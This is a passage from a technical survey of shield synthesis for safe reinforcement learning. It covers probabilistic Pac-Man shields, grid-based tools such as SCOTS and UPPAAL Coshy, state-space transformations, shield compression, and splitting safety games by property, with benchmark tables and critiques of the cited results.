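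- They limited the horizon to 10 steps. Over an unlimited time the probability of being caught is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, and errors in the learned ghost model build up over long horizons.
- They computed the shield separately for each state in which Pac-Man has to choose. Each computation needs only the states reachable within 10 steps, and different processor cores can work on different states.
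- They treated each ghost separately and combined the resulting probabilities.
- They ignored ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within the horizon.

Treating each ghost separately greatly reduces the number of positions to analyze. In a maze with 200 free cells, Pac-Man and four ghosts have $200^5$, or 320 billion, joint positions. Pac-Man and one ghost have 40,000, so the four separate problems have 160,000 in total.

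After these reductions, Storm had to solve many models of roughly a million states each. The times are for a single core:

| Maze | Ghosts | Storm calls | Time (s) | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | 0% | 0% |

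Each call took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds on average, with no upward trend. The total time grew to five and a half hours because the number of calls grew. Memory was not a problem, since each model could be discarded after use.

The shield improved the average score in every maze, but Pac-Man still could not win the largest one. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a 10-step horizon is too short for the shield to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

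Separating the ghosts may also contribute. The stated justification is that being caught by one ghost is statistically independent of being caught by another. This is true for a fixed route, but the computation assumes the best escape route from each ghost, and these routes can conflict. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost coming from each end, he can escape the left one by going right and the right one by going left. Each separate risk can be 0 even though he is certain to be caught. The combined risk can therefore be too low, which makes the shield too permissive.

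In a second case study, a forklift in a warehouse must avoid other vehicles. The shield covers only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest. Shielding two crossings raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference, so a partial shield gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

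### Stronger guarantees on small models

Two papers from May 2026 address weaknesses in the guarantees of these shields. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between per-action thresholds and the risk of the whole run. It proves that no shield can always keep the total risk below a limit strictly between 0 and 1 and also never interfere with a safe agent.

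Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the agent's probability of dying must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room meets this limit, but one that would choose it in both rooms is certain to die. When the agent tries to take the fatal action in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B.

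Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that remember the agent's earlier choices. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices the agent wanted to make, as long as the worst behaviour the shield then allows stays within the limit. In a power-management model, a reckless agent had a 47.9% probability of failure, and a threshold shield left this unchanged for limits of 1%, 5% and 20%. The online shield reduced it to an estimated 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2% for the same limits.

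*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) deals with transition probabilities that are known only from samples. It replaces each probability with an interval that very likely contains the true value, and assumes the worst values within these intervals. In the icy path example, if the chance of falling when stepping back is only known to lie between 10% and 30%, the solver uses 30%, and the risk of going fast rises from 4.35% to 6.45%. More samples narrow the intervals and make the shield less strict.

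Their shield also tracks a budget for the remaining risk, which the agent must divide in advance among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, it can assign the whole budget to room A and none to room B. This avoids the impossibility result because the shield no longer needs an assumption about what the agent would have done elsewhere.

The models in both papers are small:

| Paper | Model | States |
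|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | Slippery corridor | 15 |
| | Power management | 797 |
| | Drone delivery, 13 × 8 grid | 1,859 |
| | Drone delivery, 21 × 15 grid | about 87,000 |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Grid with bombs | 225 |
| | Media streaming | 1,040 |
| | Media streaming with a danger level | 2,222 |
| | Pac-Man | 4,624 |
| | Grid with bombs and a time limit | 4,950 |

Several of these are already reduced models. The second streaming environment has 44,440 possible observations, but the shield ignores the data buffer, which affects only the reward. The Pac-Man model leaves out up to $2^{28}$ combinations of coins.

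In the first paper, Storm computed the lowest risks for each of the four models in less than a second, and even the online shields answered at least 700 queries per second, so solving time was not the obstacle. When the probabilities are unknown, shielding also requires sampling, and the number of samples grows with the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used up to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. At 20,000 samples per pair, the 225-state grid with five actions needs 22.5 million samples.

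## Shields for continuous systems: grids, SCOTS and UPPAAL Stratego

Distances, speeds and voltages vary continuously, so a physical system has infinitely many states. The usual way to get a finite game is to divide the state space into grid cells and treat each cell as one state. At run time, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state and applies that cell's action mask.

### From a continuous space to a game on cells

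For example, a car with no reverse gear drives towards a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall in metres and its speed $v$ in metres per second. Once a second, the controller either keeps the speed or brakes, which reduces it by 2 m/s. A grid divides the state space into cells of 1 m by 1 m/s.

To build the game, a program must compute, for every cell and action, which cells the car can be in at the next decision. Suppose the car is 10 to 11 m from the wall, drives at 4 to 5 m/s and brakes. It covers $v-1$ metres in the next second, so it ends up 6 to 8 m from the wall with a speed of 2 to 3 m/s. This box covers two cells, and the game gets a transition to each. The car's motion isn't random, but the environment player chooses between the two cells because the grid doesn't record where in the old cell the car was.

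The solver then runs the usual fixed-point loop, starting with the cells that lie wholly inside the safe set. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) state the theorem behind the method in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*: a shield for the cells is also a shield for the continuous system if the transitions include every cell the system can reach.

The converse fails. Below 1 m/s the car needs less than 25 cm to stop, but if it starts to brake at exactly 10 m, it stops in the next cell nearer the wall. That cell also covers speeds from 0 to 1 m/s, so in the game the car may still be creeping. The environment can therefore move it one cell closer in every round until it hits the wall. Every cell is lost and no shield exists on this grid, although a real driver can avoid the wall by braking in time. Smaller cells don't help here, because the stopped car always shares a cell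 with creeping ones. They do help in many other systems, but the grid then has more cells to compute.

A grid with 100 cells per dimension has $10^6$ cells in three dimensions and $10^{12}$ in six. At one bit per action, the masks for $10^{12}$ cells and eight actions fill a terabyte. The transitions take more space. If the box after one step overlaps two cells in each dimension, each cell-action pair has 8 successors in three dimensions and 64 in six, so each action has 8 million transitions in three dimensions and 64 trillion in six.

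Storing the transitions therefore takes most of the memory, unless the tool recomputes them when needed. Kim and Arcak (2018), in *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable*, describe this step as the obstacle in high dimensions and assemble the transition relation from smaller modules. In the car example, the new speed depends only on the old speed and the action, so one module can handle speed without using distance. Whether building the transitions or solving the game takes longer depends on the tool.

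### SCOTS

SCOTS (Rungger and Zamani, 2016) is a C++ tool that computes controllers for systems described by differential equations. The user supplies the equations, the range and cell width of each variable, a grid of possible control inputs and the time between decisions. The user also describes the safe set, or a target set to reach, with polytopes and ellipsoids, and can add bounds on disturbances and measurement errors.

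SCOTS simulates only the centre of each cell. To cover the rest of the cell it uses a growth bound, which limits how far two solutions can drift apart in one time step. Without disturbances or measurement errors, a cell with half-widths $r$ turns into a box with half-widths

$$r' = e^{L\tau} r,$$

where $\tau$ is the time step and the matrix $L$ bounds the partial derivatives of the equation. For the car, the only nonzero entry of $L$ is the effect of speed on distance, and half-widths of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s become 1 m and 0.5 m/s. The centre of the cell in the example moves to 7 m and 2.5 m/s, which gives the same box as before. In nonlinear systems the box is usually larger than the set of true end points. The shield is then stricter than it need be, but still safe at the decision times. If the box reaches beyond the grid, SCOTS rules the action out in that cell.

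For a safety specification, the controller that SCOTS saves lists every input that keeps the system in the winning region, so it is already an action mask.

SCOTS stores sets and transitions as BDDs. Rungger and Zamani compare it with two other tools on a vehicle that must drive around obstacles to reach a target. The state has three variables, two for position and one for orientation, and a grid spacing of 0.2 gives about 91,000 cells before obstacles are removed.

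| Tool | Transitions | Building them (s) | Solving the game (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessoa (BDDs) | 34.0 million | 13,509 | 535 |
| SCOTS (BDDs) | 37.3 million | 100 | 413 |
| SCOTS, obstacles removed first | 19.0 million | 53 | 210 |
| Unpublished tool from a Munich university | 28.4 million | 2.33 | 0.22 |

The processors differ, but not by enough to explain gaps this large. Pessoa spent nearly all its time computing transitions, partly because it computes some of them in Matlab. SCOTS spent about 80% of its time solving the game. The Munich tool was over 40 times as fast as SCOTS at computing transitions and almost 1,900 times as fast at solving the game. Rungger and Zamani attribute the first gap mainly to managing BDDs, and the second partly to an algorithm that, like Dijkstra's shortest-path method, avoids repeated passes over the whole game.

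The other published test is a safety problem for a voltage converter with two state variables. SCOTS built the transitions in 18.1 seconds and solved the game in 75.4. CoSyMA, which can use hash tables instead of BDDs, reportedly solved the game in 8.32 seconds. BDDs did well on the circuits and discrete worlds of the synthesis competitions, where the input was already a compact formula. A grid tool has to compute its transitions cell by cell and insert them into the BDD, which took more time than it saved on these two problems.

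### Parallel hardware and grids of several resolutions

The transitions of one cell don't depend on those of any other, which lets many processors compute them in parallel. *A Map-Reduce Parallel Approach to Automatic Synthesis of Control Software* (2012) reports on an inverted pendulum whose state was measured with 26 bits, enough for 67 million cells. Sixty processors finished in about 16 hours, compared with about 25 days for the earlier single-processor tool. This speed-up of about 37 times is smaller than the hundredfold increase in the number of cells caused by adding one dimension with 100 cells.

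*AMYTISS* (Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) also runs on graphics processors. It is built for systems with random disturbances, so it turns the grid into a Markov decision process and computes probabilities over a limited number of steps. A full table would need a probability for every pair of cells under every input. When the probabilities fall off quickly, AMYTISS saves memory by storing only those for cells near the expected next state. Lavaei and colleagues used it to compute an automatic parking controller for a seven-variable model of a BMW 320i. At 100 cells per dimension that model would have $10^{14}$ cells, so its grid has to be much coarser. The computed probabilities can differ from the true ones by an amount that depends on the cell width, the number of steps and how sharply the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring states.

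Other tools put small cells only where they are needed. Mascot extends SCOTS with several layers of grids and explores the fine ones only on demand. It was five times as fast as SCOTS on a standard problem of reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, according to its web page, MPI-SWS's *Mascot Scalable Controller Synthesis*. ARCS, a prototype presented in *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (2018), splits cells during synthesis and uses a BDD encoding that reflects which cells are neighbours.

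*Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) reduces the search for actions but does not change the cells. It groups states that behave alike and first tries actions that have already worked elsewhere in the group. This could also speed up the loop for a shield, since one safe action is enough to keep a cell. The finished mask still requires checking every action in every remaining cell.

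### Estimating the transitions by simulation

UPPAAL Stratego, developed at Aalborg University, learns control strategies by reinforcement learning and estimates their risks from simulated runs. Its models can be hybrid, combining differential equations with sudden changes, such as a ball bouncing off the ground. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide exactly which cells are reachable, and methods guaranteed to enclose all reachable states can be very slow.

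In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the transitions by simulation. They place $n$ evenly spaced points per dimension in each cell, or $n^k$ points in $k$ dimensions, and simulate the system from each point until the next decision. Every cell in which a simulation ends counts as a successor of the original cell. If the outcome is partly random, they treat the random quantity as another dimension to sample, or use its worst value where they know it.

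Their main example is a ball that loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds a player may hit it downwards, which works only if it is at least 4 m high, and the shield must prevent the ball from coming to rest. They compared sampling with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses all reachable states:

| Method | Cells | Points per cell or time step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
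| Sampling | 900,000 | 4 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| | | 16 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| | | 256 | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 3.6 million | 4 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run found |
| | | 16 | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| | | 256 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach | 3.6 million | 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state lost |
| | | 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | shield with proof |

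With 16 points per cell, sampling was 130 times as fast as the JuliaReach run that succeeded. It also worked on the coarser grid, where JuliaReach could not prove that any shield exists.

Sampling weakens the safety guarantee because it can miss a transition, and the shield may then allow an action that leads to a lost state, as happened with four points per cell on the coarser grid. Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield for a million episodes with an agent that picked randomly among the allowed actions. Where they saw no violation, they concluded with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe episode was at least 99.9999%. They chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would test the shield less. But a learning agent could visit a gap in the shield more often than a random one, for instance if the gap leads to a reward.

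In a separate test, they drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the estimated transitions included the true next cell. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, the true cell was included in over 99% of cases. A missed transition does harm only if it leads to a lost cell and the other transitions gave no reason to block the action, so the shields fail far less often than transitions are missed.

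On the finer grid, raising the points per cell from 4 to 256 multiplies the number of simulations by 64 but the running time by only 3.4. A straight line fits the measured times well, with about 16 minutes that do not depend on the number of points. At 16 points per cell, simulation therefore takes only about 3 of the 19 minutes, and the rest goes to solving the game and handling the grid. In the JuliaReach runs, computing the transitions must have taken nearly all the time, since the game has the same cells.

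The other case studies with published synthesis times are a car that follows another without crashing, a voltage converter and an oil pump. The times below are for two to four points per dimension:

| System | Cells | Time | Shield found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 190,000 | 2 min | no |
| | 1.5 million | 13–36 min | yes |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 41 s–3.5 min | only with two points |
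| | 1.7 million | 4–18 min | yes |
| | 7.0 million | 16–79 min | yes |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 3 min | no |
| | 1.1 million | 32 min–5 h 23 min | yes |

The oil pump has the most dimensions, so the number of points per cell grows fastest there, and simulation dominates.

On the converter's coarsest grid, the program found a shield with two sample points per dimension, and a million episodes revealed no violation. With three or four points, it found additional transitions that meant safety could not be guaranteed from the initial state. An exact computation would include those transitions too, so no shield on that grid can be proved safe from the initial state. The two-point shield worked anyway, probably because the extra transitions came from the coarseness of the cells and the real converter could not follow them in sequence to an unsafe state.

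*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into UPPAAL and makes it fully automatic for UPPAAL's models, including ones that call external C code or have irregular intervals between decisions. The tool cannot easily recognise every source of randomness in such models, so it draws random outcomes and repeats each simulation $m$ times, which can miss rare events. For example, if only one sample point in a cell can lead to a crash, with probability 5%, then 20 repetitions miss it 36% of the time.

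The user of Coshy also has to decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe, because a very fast ball can leave any range the user sets. If it counts as safe, the shield gives no protection beyond the edge, and if it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

### Choosing coordinates that fit the grid

The car in front of the wall had no shield on any grid of distances and speeds. It has one if the grid uses a different coordinate, the distance from the wall at which the car would stop if it braked now:

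$$s = d - v^2/4.$$

Braking leaves $s$ unchanged, so a braking car stays in the same row of cells however coarse the grid is. The boundary between safe and lost states is $s = 0$, which can be a grid line. Keeping the same speed for a second lowers $s$ by $v$. At 2 to 3 m/s, the shield therefore allows the car to keep its speed if $s$ is between 3 and 4 m, but not if $s$ is between 2 and 3 m.

In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a general method. To find a cell's successors in the new coordinates, the program converts the cell's states to the original coordinates, applies the action there and converts the results back. They prove that a shield computed this way is also safe in the original coordinates if the transitions are complete. At run time, the shield converts the current state to the new coordinates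 and looks up its cell.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle, distance from centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | angle, adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The satellite circles a centre and must avoid several round obstacles. On a square grid, its path cuts across the cells, so almost every cell near the central obstacle contains a state that leads to a cell closer in. The loop therefore marks a wide area around the obstacle as lost. With angle and distance from the centre as coordinates, flying ahead leaves the distance unchanged, and the lost area fits the obstacle closely.

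The ball's energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. Energy alone isn't enough, because the shield's decision also depends on whether the ball is high enough to hit. Adding velocity provides this information, because energy and velocity together determine the height. Energy and height don't work, since they leave open whether the ball is rising or falling, and on that grid safety can't be guaranteed from any cell.

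The paper's thousandfold speed-up for the ball is overstated, because the 19-minute baseline matches the 2023 time for a grid of 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells took 2 minutes 14 seconds, so a speed-up of 50 to 100 times is more plausible for 520,000 cells.

For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful quantity that stays constant, so they estimated a transformation. They first left out the cart's position and speed, which don't affect whether the pole falls, reducing four dimensions to two. On a 20 × 20 grid, the full loop marked every cell as lost, so they stopped it after three steps to get rough boundaries. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the safe band and replaced the angular velocity with its distance from that curve. This straightened the band, and a grid of the same size was then enough.

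This last case is the most relevant to a new system, but its gain is only about a factor of two. The large gains came from knowing the physics. The comparison is also approximate, because the grids were chosen by eye to make the plots look similar, and neither shield in any pair allows everything the other does.

### Storing the finished shield

A shield for a car or a voltage converter has to run on a small embedded processor, where a table with millions of cells may not fit. Neighbouring cells mostly have the same mask, so a decision tree can replace the table. Each inner node compares one variable with a number, for example "is the speed below 3?", and each leaf holds a mask. In the 2024 paper, trees shrank the shields on the original grids from 176,400 cells to 4,913 nodes for the satellite, from 520,000 to 940 for the ball and from 900 to 99 for the pole. In the new coordinates, the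 trees had 544, 49 and 32 nodes respectively.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote a compression algorithm called CAAP for Coshy. It starts with a single cell and tries to expand it into a larger box, one dimension at a time. A step is allowed if all cells in the larger box have the same mask, the box doesn't overlap a finished one, and what remains of every region it cuts into is still a single box. When the box can't grow, the algorithm moves to a cell that no box covers yet. The resulting shield has the same masks as the original, but it may not use the fewest possible boxes.

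| System | Cells | Synthesis | Boxes | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

Half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and all of these are lost, so part of the reduction is trivial. Memory use also falls by less than the 480-fold drop from cells to leaves. At one bit per action, the ball's full table takes about 360 kilobytes, while a tree with 2,972 leaves needs about 24 kilobytes if each inner node takes 8 bytes, which is about 15 times less. Combining compression with better coordinates makes the shield smaller still. Coshy computed a ball shield with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 boxes.

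*Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage* (2018) shrinks the binary decision diagrams that store SCOTS controllers by choosing one input where several are allowed. This method is poorly suited to shields because it would make them needlessly strict. A doctoral thesis by Salamati uses a neural representation of the abstraction to save memory during both synthesis and operation.

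### An alternative without a grid

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that finite abstractions are either too coarse to be useful or have too many states to analyse. They add that automatic tools often take hours even for simple four-dimensional systems, but the tool they cite for this is TuLiP, not SCOTS.

Their own method looks for a winning area described by a polynomial, much as the template methods for Boolean games look for one described by clauses. It starts from a trained neural network and searches for a simple program that imitates the network and is safe in simulation. For an inverted pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, one such program applies the control action $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$. A constraint solver then looks for a polynomial $E$ that is positive on all unsafe states,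 at most zero on the initial states, and never increases while the program controls the system. If the solver finds one, the program can keep the system in the area $E \le 0$ forever. If the proof covers only some of the initial states, the method adds further programs for the rest.

At run time the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the area, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the program chooses the action for that step.

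Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 variables, and synthesis took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. Five of the harder ones show how little the time depended on the number of variables. The last two columns count unsafe runs of the network alone, out of 1,000, and the shield's interventions:

| System | Variables | Synthesis (s) | Unsafe runs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
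| Pendulum | 2 | 1,107 | 60 | 65 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 998 | 47 | 1,799 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 609 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1,217 | 40 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 618 | 371 | 93,703 |

The shields prevented all the violations. But the area is specific to a few programs and can be much smaller than the full winning region, so the shield may block actions that a grid shield would allow. For the oscillator, 26% of the interventions were unnecessary. Higher-degree polynomials can describe larger areas, but for the eight-car platoon the solver found none of degree 8 within two hours. The proofs apply to polynomial models, so for the pendulum Zhu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial terms with Taylor approximations, and the proof covers the approximate model.

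The objection is now much weaker for systems with two or three variables. SCOTS took under nine minutes on the three-variable vehicle in 2016, and computing the 2024 shield for the pole took a quarter of a second. That shield ignores the cart's position, but the version used by Zhu and colleagues must also keep the cart within 0.3 m of its starting point, so it needs all four variables. A full grid with 100 cells per dimension would then have $10^8$ cells. If time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, the voltage converter's 16 to 79 minutes for 7 million cells would become 4 to 19 hours, so "hours" is still about right for a fine grid in four dimensions. In 16 dimensions, even ten cells per dimension make $10^{16}$ cells, and computing transitions faster does not reduce that number.

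Recent work on systems with unknown dynamics also relies on a grid. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) learn from recorded transitions how likely the system is to stay safe, and evaluate this probability on a grid of points with spacing $\delta$. To cover the states between the points, they subtract $dL\delta$ from each estimated probability, where $d$ is the number of features in the model and $L$ limits how fast the features change with the state. Even with unlimited data, an action passes a 95% threshold only if $dL\delta$ is at most 0.05. With ten features and $L = 1$, this requires 200 points per unit of length in every dimension, or 8 million for a cube with sides of length 1.

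## Splitting one agent's game by property or by model component

Splitting a safety game into smaller games means their state counts are added instead of multiplied. For the three water tanks with separate valves, one game with 216 million combinations of live states becomes three games with 1,800 live states in total. However, when several rules restrict the same action, the separate solutions can contradict each other.

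### Dropping variables that cannot affect safety

The simplest reduction removes variables without splitting the game. A program starts with the variables in the safety rule, adds every variable that influences the next value of one already included, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The resulting set is the rule's cone of influence. Removing the variables outside it doesn't change any mask.

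In the braking game, the crash rule depends on the distance, the next distance depends on the speed, and the next speed depends on the old speed and the action. Suppose the model also includes an odometer and the brake temperature. The odometer can be removed because it affects none of the other quantities, even though the speed affects it. The brake temperature must be kept if hot brakes slow the car less.

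If the temperature makes the game too large, the solver can leave it out of the state and let the environment choose a new value in every round. The shield is then safe but stricter, because it must be safe for the worst brakes in every round. Fixing the temperature at "cold" would be unsafe, because the shield would allow speeds from which a car with hot brakes cannot stop.

UPPAAL Coshy fixes each variable omitted from the grid at its value in the model's initial state. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it has the same value whenever the agent acts, or if it merely records performance. In the bouncing ball example, they omit a counter that records the penalty for hits and a clock that times the player's decisions. The clock affects the game, but it is always 0 when the player chooses, so fixing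 it at 0 is harmless.

In a probabilistic model, the reduction also has to preserve quantities such as expected cost. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) studies agents with a limit on their expected safety cost, and drops details only if a policy has the same expected safety cost in the reduced model as in the full one.

### One game per property

When there are several properties, each has its own cone of influence and can have its own small game. The solver computes a winning region and masks for each game, then allows an action only if every mask contains it.

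Solving the parts separately sometimes already gives the exact answer. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) proves that a solver can treat the parts of a specification separately if no two parts share an output and the parts together are equivalent to the whole. This result covers the three tanks because each valve rule concerns only its own valve. It would not cover them if another rule forbade filling two tanks at once.

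For an example of properties that share an action, suppose a truck drives behind the car in the braking game, and a second rule forbids braking while the truck is close. In each round the environment decides whether it is. Taken alone, the second game is always won, because the car can keep its speed. The crash game has its 28 winning states. Now let the car be at distance 3 and speed 3 with the car ahead standing still and the truck close. The crash rule allows only braking and the truck rule allows anything except braking. Both small games are won, no action satisfies both rules, and the joint game is lost. (The probabilistic Pac-Man shields, which treat each ghost separately, have no repair for conflicts of this kind.)

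Removing this one state isn't enough, because the environment may be able to force the car into it from other states. The fix is to run the usual controllable-predecessor loop on the joint game, starting from the intersection. This gives the exact winning region $W$ of the joint game. To see why, let $W_i$ be the winning region for property $i$, extended to all variables.

1. $W$ lies inside every $W_i$. From a state in $W$, the system has a strategy that keeps all the properties, so it keeps property $i$. In the small game the system can follow the same strategy by simulating the missing variables itself.
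2. The loop never removes a state of $W$. If $F$ contains $W$, the system can force the next state from $W$ into $W$, and so into $F$. Hence $W \subseteq F \cap \mathrm{Pre}(F)$.
3. When the loop stops, the system can stay in $F$ for ever, and no state in $F$ breaks a rule. So $F \subseteq W$, and the two are equal.

How much work the head start saves depends on the conflicts. If the first pass removes nothing, the intersection was exact and the solver is finished. With the truck, the repair goes a long way:

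| States left after pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the intersection | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Starting from all safe states | 32 | 26 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

If the truck stays close forever, a moving car can never slow down and eventually hits the car ahead, so only the eight states with speed 0 remain. Both loops need eight passes to compute this, so the split saved no passes and added the work of solving the crash game first.

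Safety properties suit this method because each safety game has a single most permissive mask that contains all winning strategies. *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (Filiot, Jin and Raskin) points out that games in which something must happen infinitely often have no such mask. For those games, researchers combine "strategy templates", which describe many winning strategies at once. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) proves that if the templates don't conflict, the joint winning region is exactly the intersection of the individual winning regions. In tests on four games with 26 to 55 states, *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) found that conflicts became more frequent as the number of objectives grew. Nobody seems to have published such a count for safety rules, but each added rule could conflict with the others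 there too.

### What the split gained in synthesis tools

In *Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, Filiot, Jin and Raskin present an early solver of this kind for temporal-logic specifications, which they translate into safety games. They call the complete set of masks a "master plan" and give two ways to combine the plans of the small games. The backward algorithm intersects the plans, runs one predecessor step on the joint game, and passes the result back to the small games, where an action stays only if some joint state still allows it. It then solves the small games again and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The forward algorithm starts at the initial state and builds only the joint states that the remaining actions can reach.

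These are total times in seconds for a family of growing specifications. The split version solved the small games backwards and the joint game forwards:

| Specification | Undivided, backward | Undivided, forward | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 3.4 | 4.36 | 3.16 | 1.73 |
| 3.6 | 110 | 10.7 | 2.79 |
| 3.7 | 686 | 28.8 | 3.98 |

The factor of 172 in the last row is partly due to the forward search, which also helps without a split. The split saved about 25 seconds compared with the undivided forward search, almost all of it by building smaller automata. The automata for the parts have 140 states in total, compared with 344 for the whole formula.

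On a larger example, a buffer controller, existing tools could not build the automaton for the whole formula, but splitting the formula made the games solvable. Checking time depended on how the solver combined the parts. With two senders and six receivers, it took 889 seconds to check with all parts combined at once, 1,164 seconds with a binary tree, and 335 seconds with a grouping chosen by the user. Splitting did not remove the exponential growth, and with seven receivers the user's grouping took 1,651 seconds, almost five times as long as with six.

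Computing a shield would take longer than these figures suggest. For the joint game, Filiot and colleagues used an optimisation that explores only enough of the game to find one winning strategy. They note that it cannot produce the master plan, which a shield needs.

Brenguier and colleagues work with circuits, in which the separate rules are no longer visible. Their program recovers some of them by rewriting the error condition as an "or" of smaller conditions. For example, "$x_1$ and not ($x_2$ and $x_4$)" becomes "$x_1$ and not $x_2$, or $x_1$ and not $x_4$", which gives two small games. It could split 351 of 674 benchmarks, with a median of 21 small games. They then compared three ways of putting the solutions together:

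- *All at once*: intersect all the solutions and run the loop on the full game.
- *Pair by pair*: merge and repair two games at a time, preferring pairs that share many variables and have a small joint diagram.
- *Back and forth*: after each step of the full loop, look for states of a small game that are now lost whatever the missing variables are, and solve that small game again without them.

All three return every safe combination of state and moves, which is what a shield needs. The table shows how many games each solved:

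| Games | Total | Undivided | All at once | Pair by pair | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 75 | 36 | 75 | – | – |
| Washing tanks | 256 | 132 | 152 | – | – |
| Load balancing | 68 | 38 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Buffer | 46 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| AMBA bus arbiter | 108 | 106 | 84 | 76 | 93 |

Matrix multiplication is close to ideal for splitting, because each entry of the result depends on one row and one column. The washing tanks conflict, since some of them must not be full at the same time, but splitting still helped. One of the buffer games solved has 22,662 state bits, about as many as the largest "gb" games, which no solver in the 350-game comparison could solve.

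The split made things worse on the bus arbiter. A likely reason is that the arbiter must meet its guarantees only while the environment meets a list of assumptions. Each small game then contains one guarantee and all the assumptions, so it may not be much smaller than the full game. Filiot and colleagues reduce this duplication by dropping an assumption from a small game if it shares no variables with the guarantee. This cut the time for one specification from 10.3 seconds to 1.6, compared with 7.1 for the undivided backward method. Dropping an assumption gives the environment more freedom, so a shield computed this way stays safe but can be too strict, and in one of their examples no winning strategy remained.

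The undivided method solved 572 of the 674 benchmarks, and 20 more were solved by at least one of the split methods. Brenguier and colleagues recommend running all the methods in parallel, which seems right given how badly the split did on the arbiter.

### Reusing the small games

Splitting by property can reduce the number of games to solve even when it makes no game smaller. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. With 20 possible obstacles there are 1,048,576 combinations, too many to compute a shield for each. They instead compute one shield per obstacle in advance, which means solving 20 games, each on the full grid of robot states. When the robot sees a set of obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow, then repeatedly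 deletes states with no action left and the actions that could lead to them.

Computing the shields in advance took minutes. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long. Most of the work on each obstacle can therefore be reused, but combining the shields is still slow for a fast-moving robot.

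### Splitting the model under partial observability

An agent with limited sensors often doesn't know which state it is in. Its shield has to work with the belief support, the set of all states that fit what the agent has observed and done. A model with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ of these sets, so a grid with 65 states can have up to $3.7 \times 10^{19}$.

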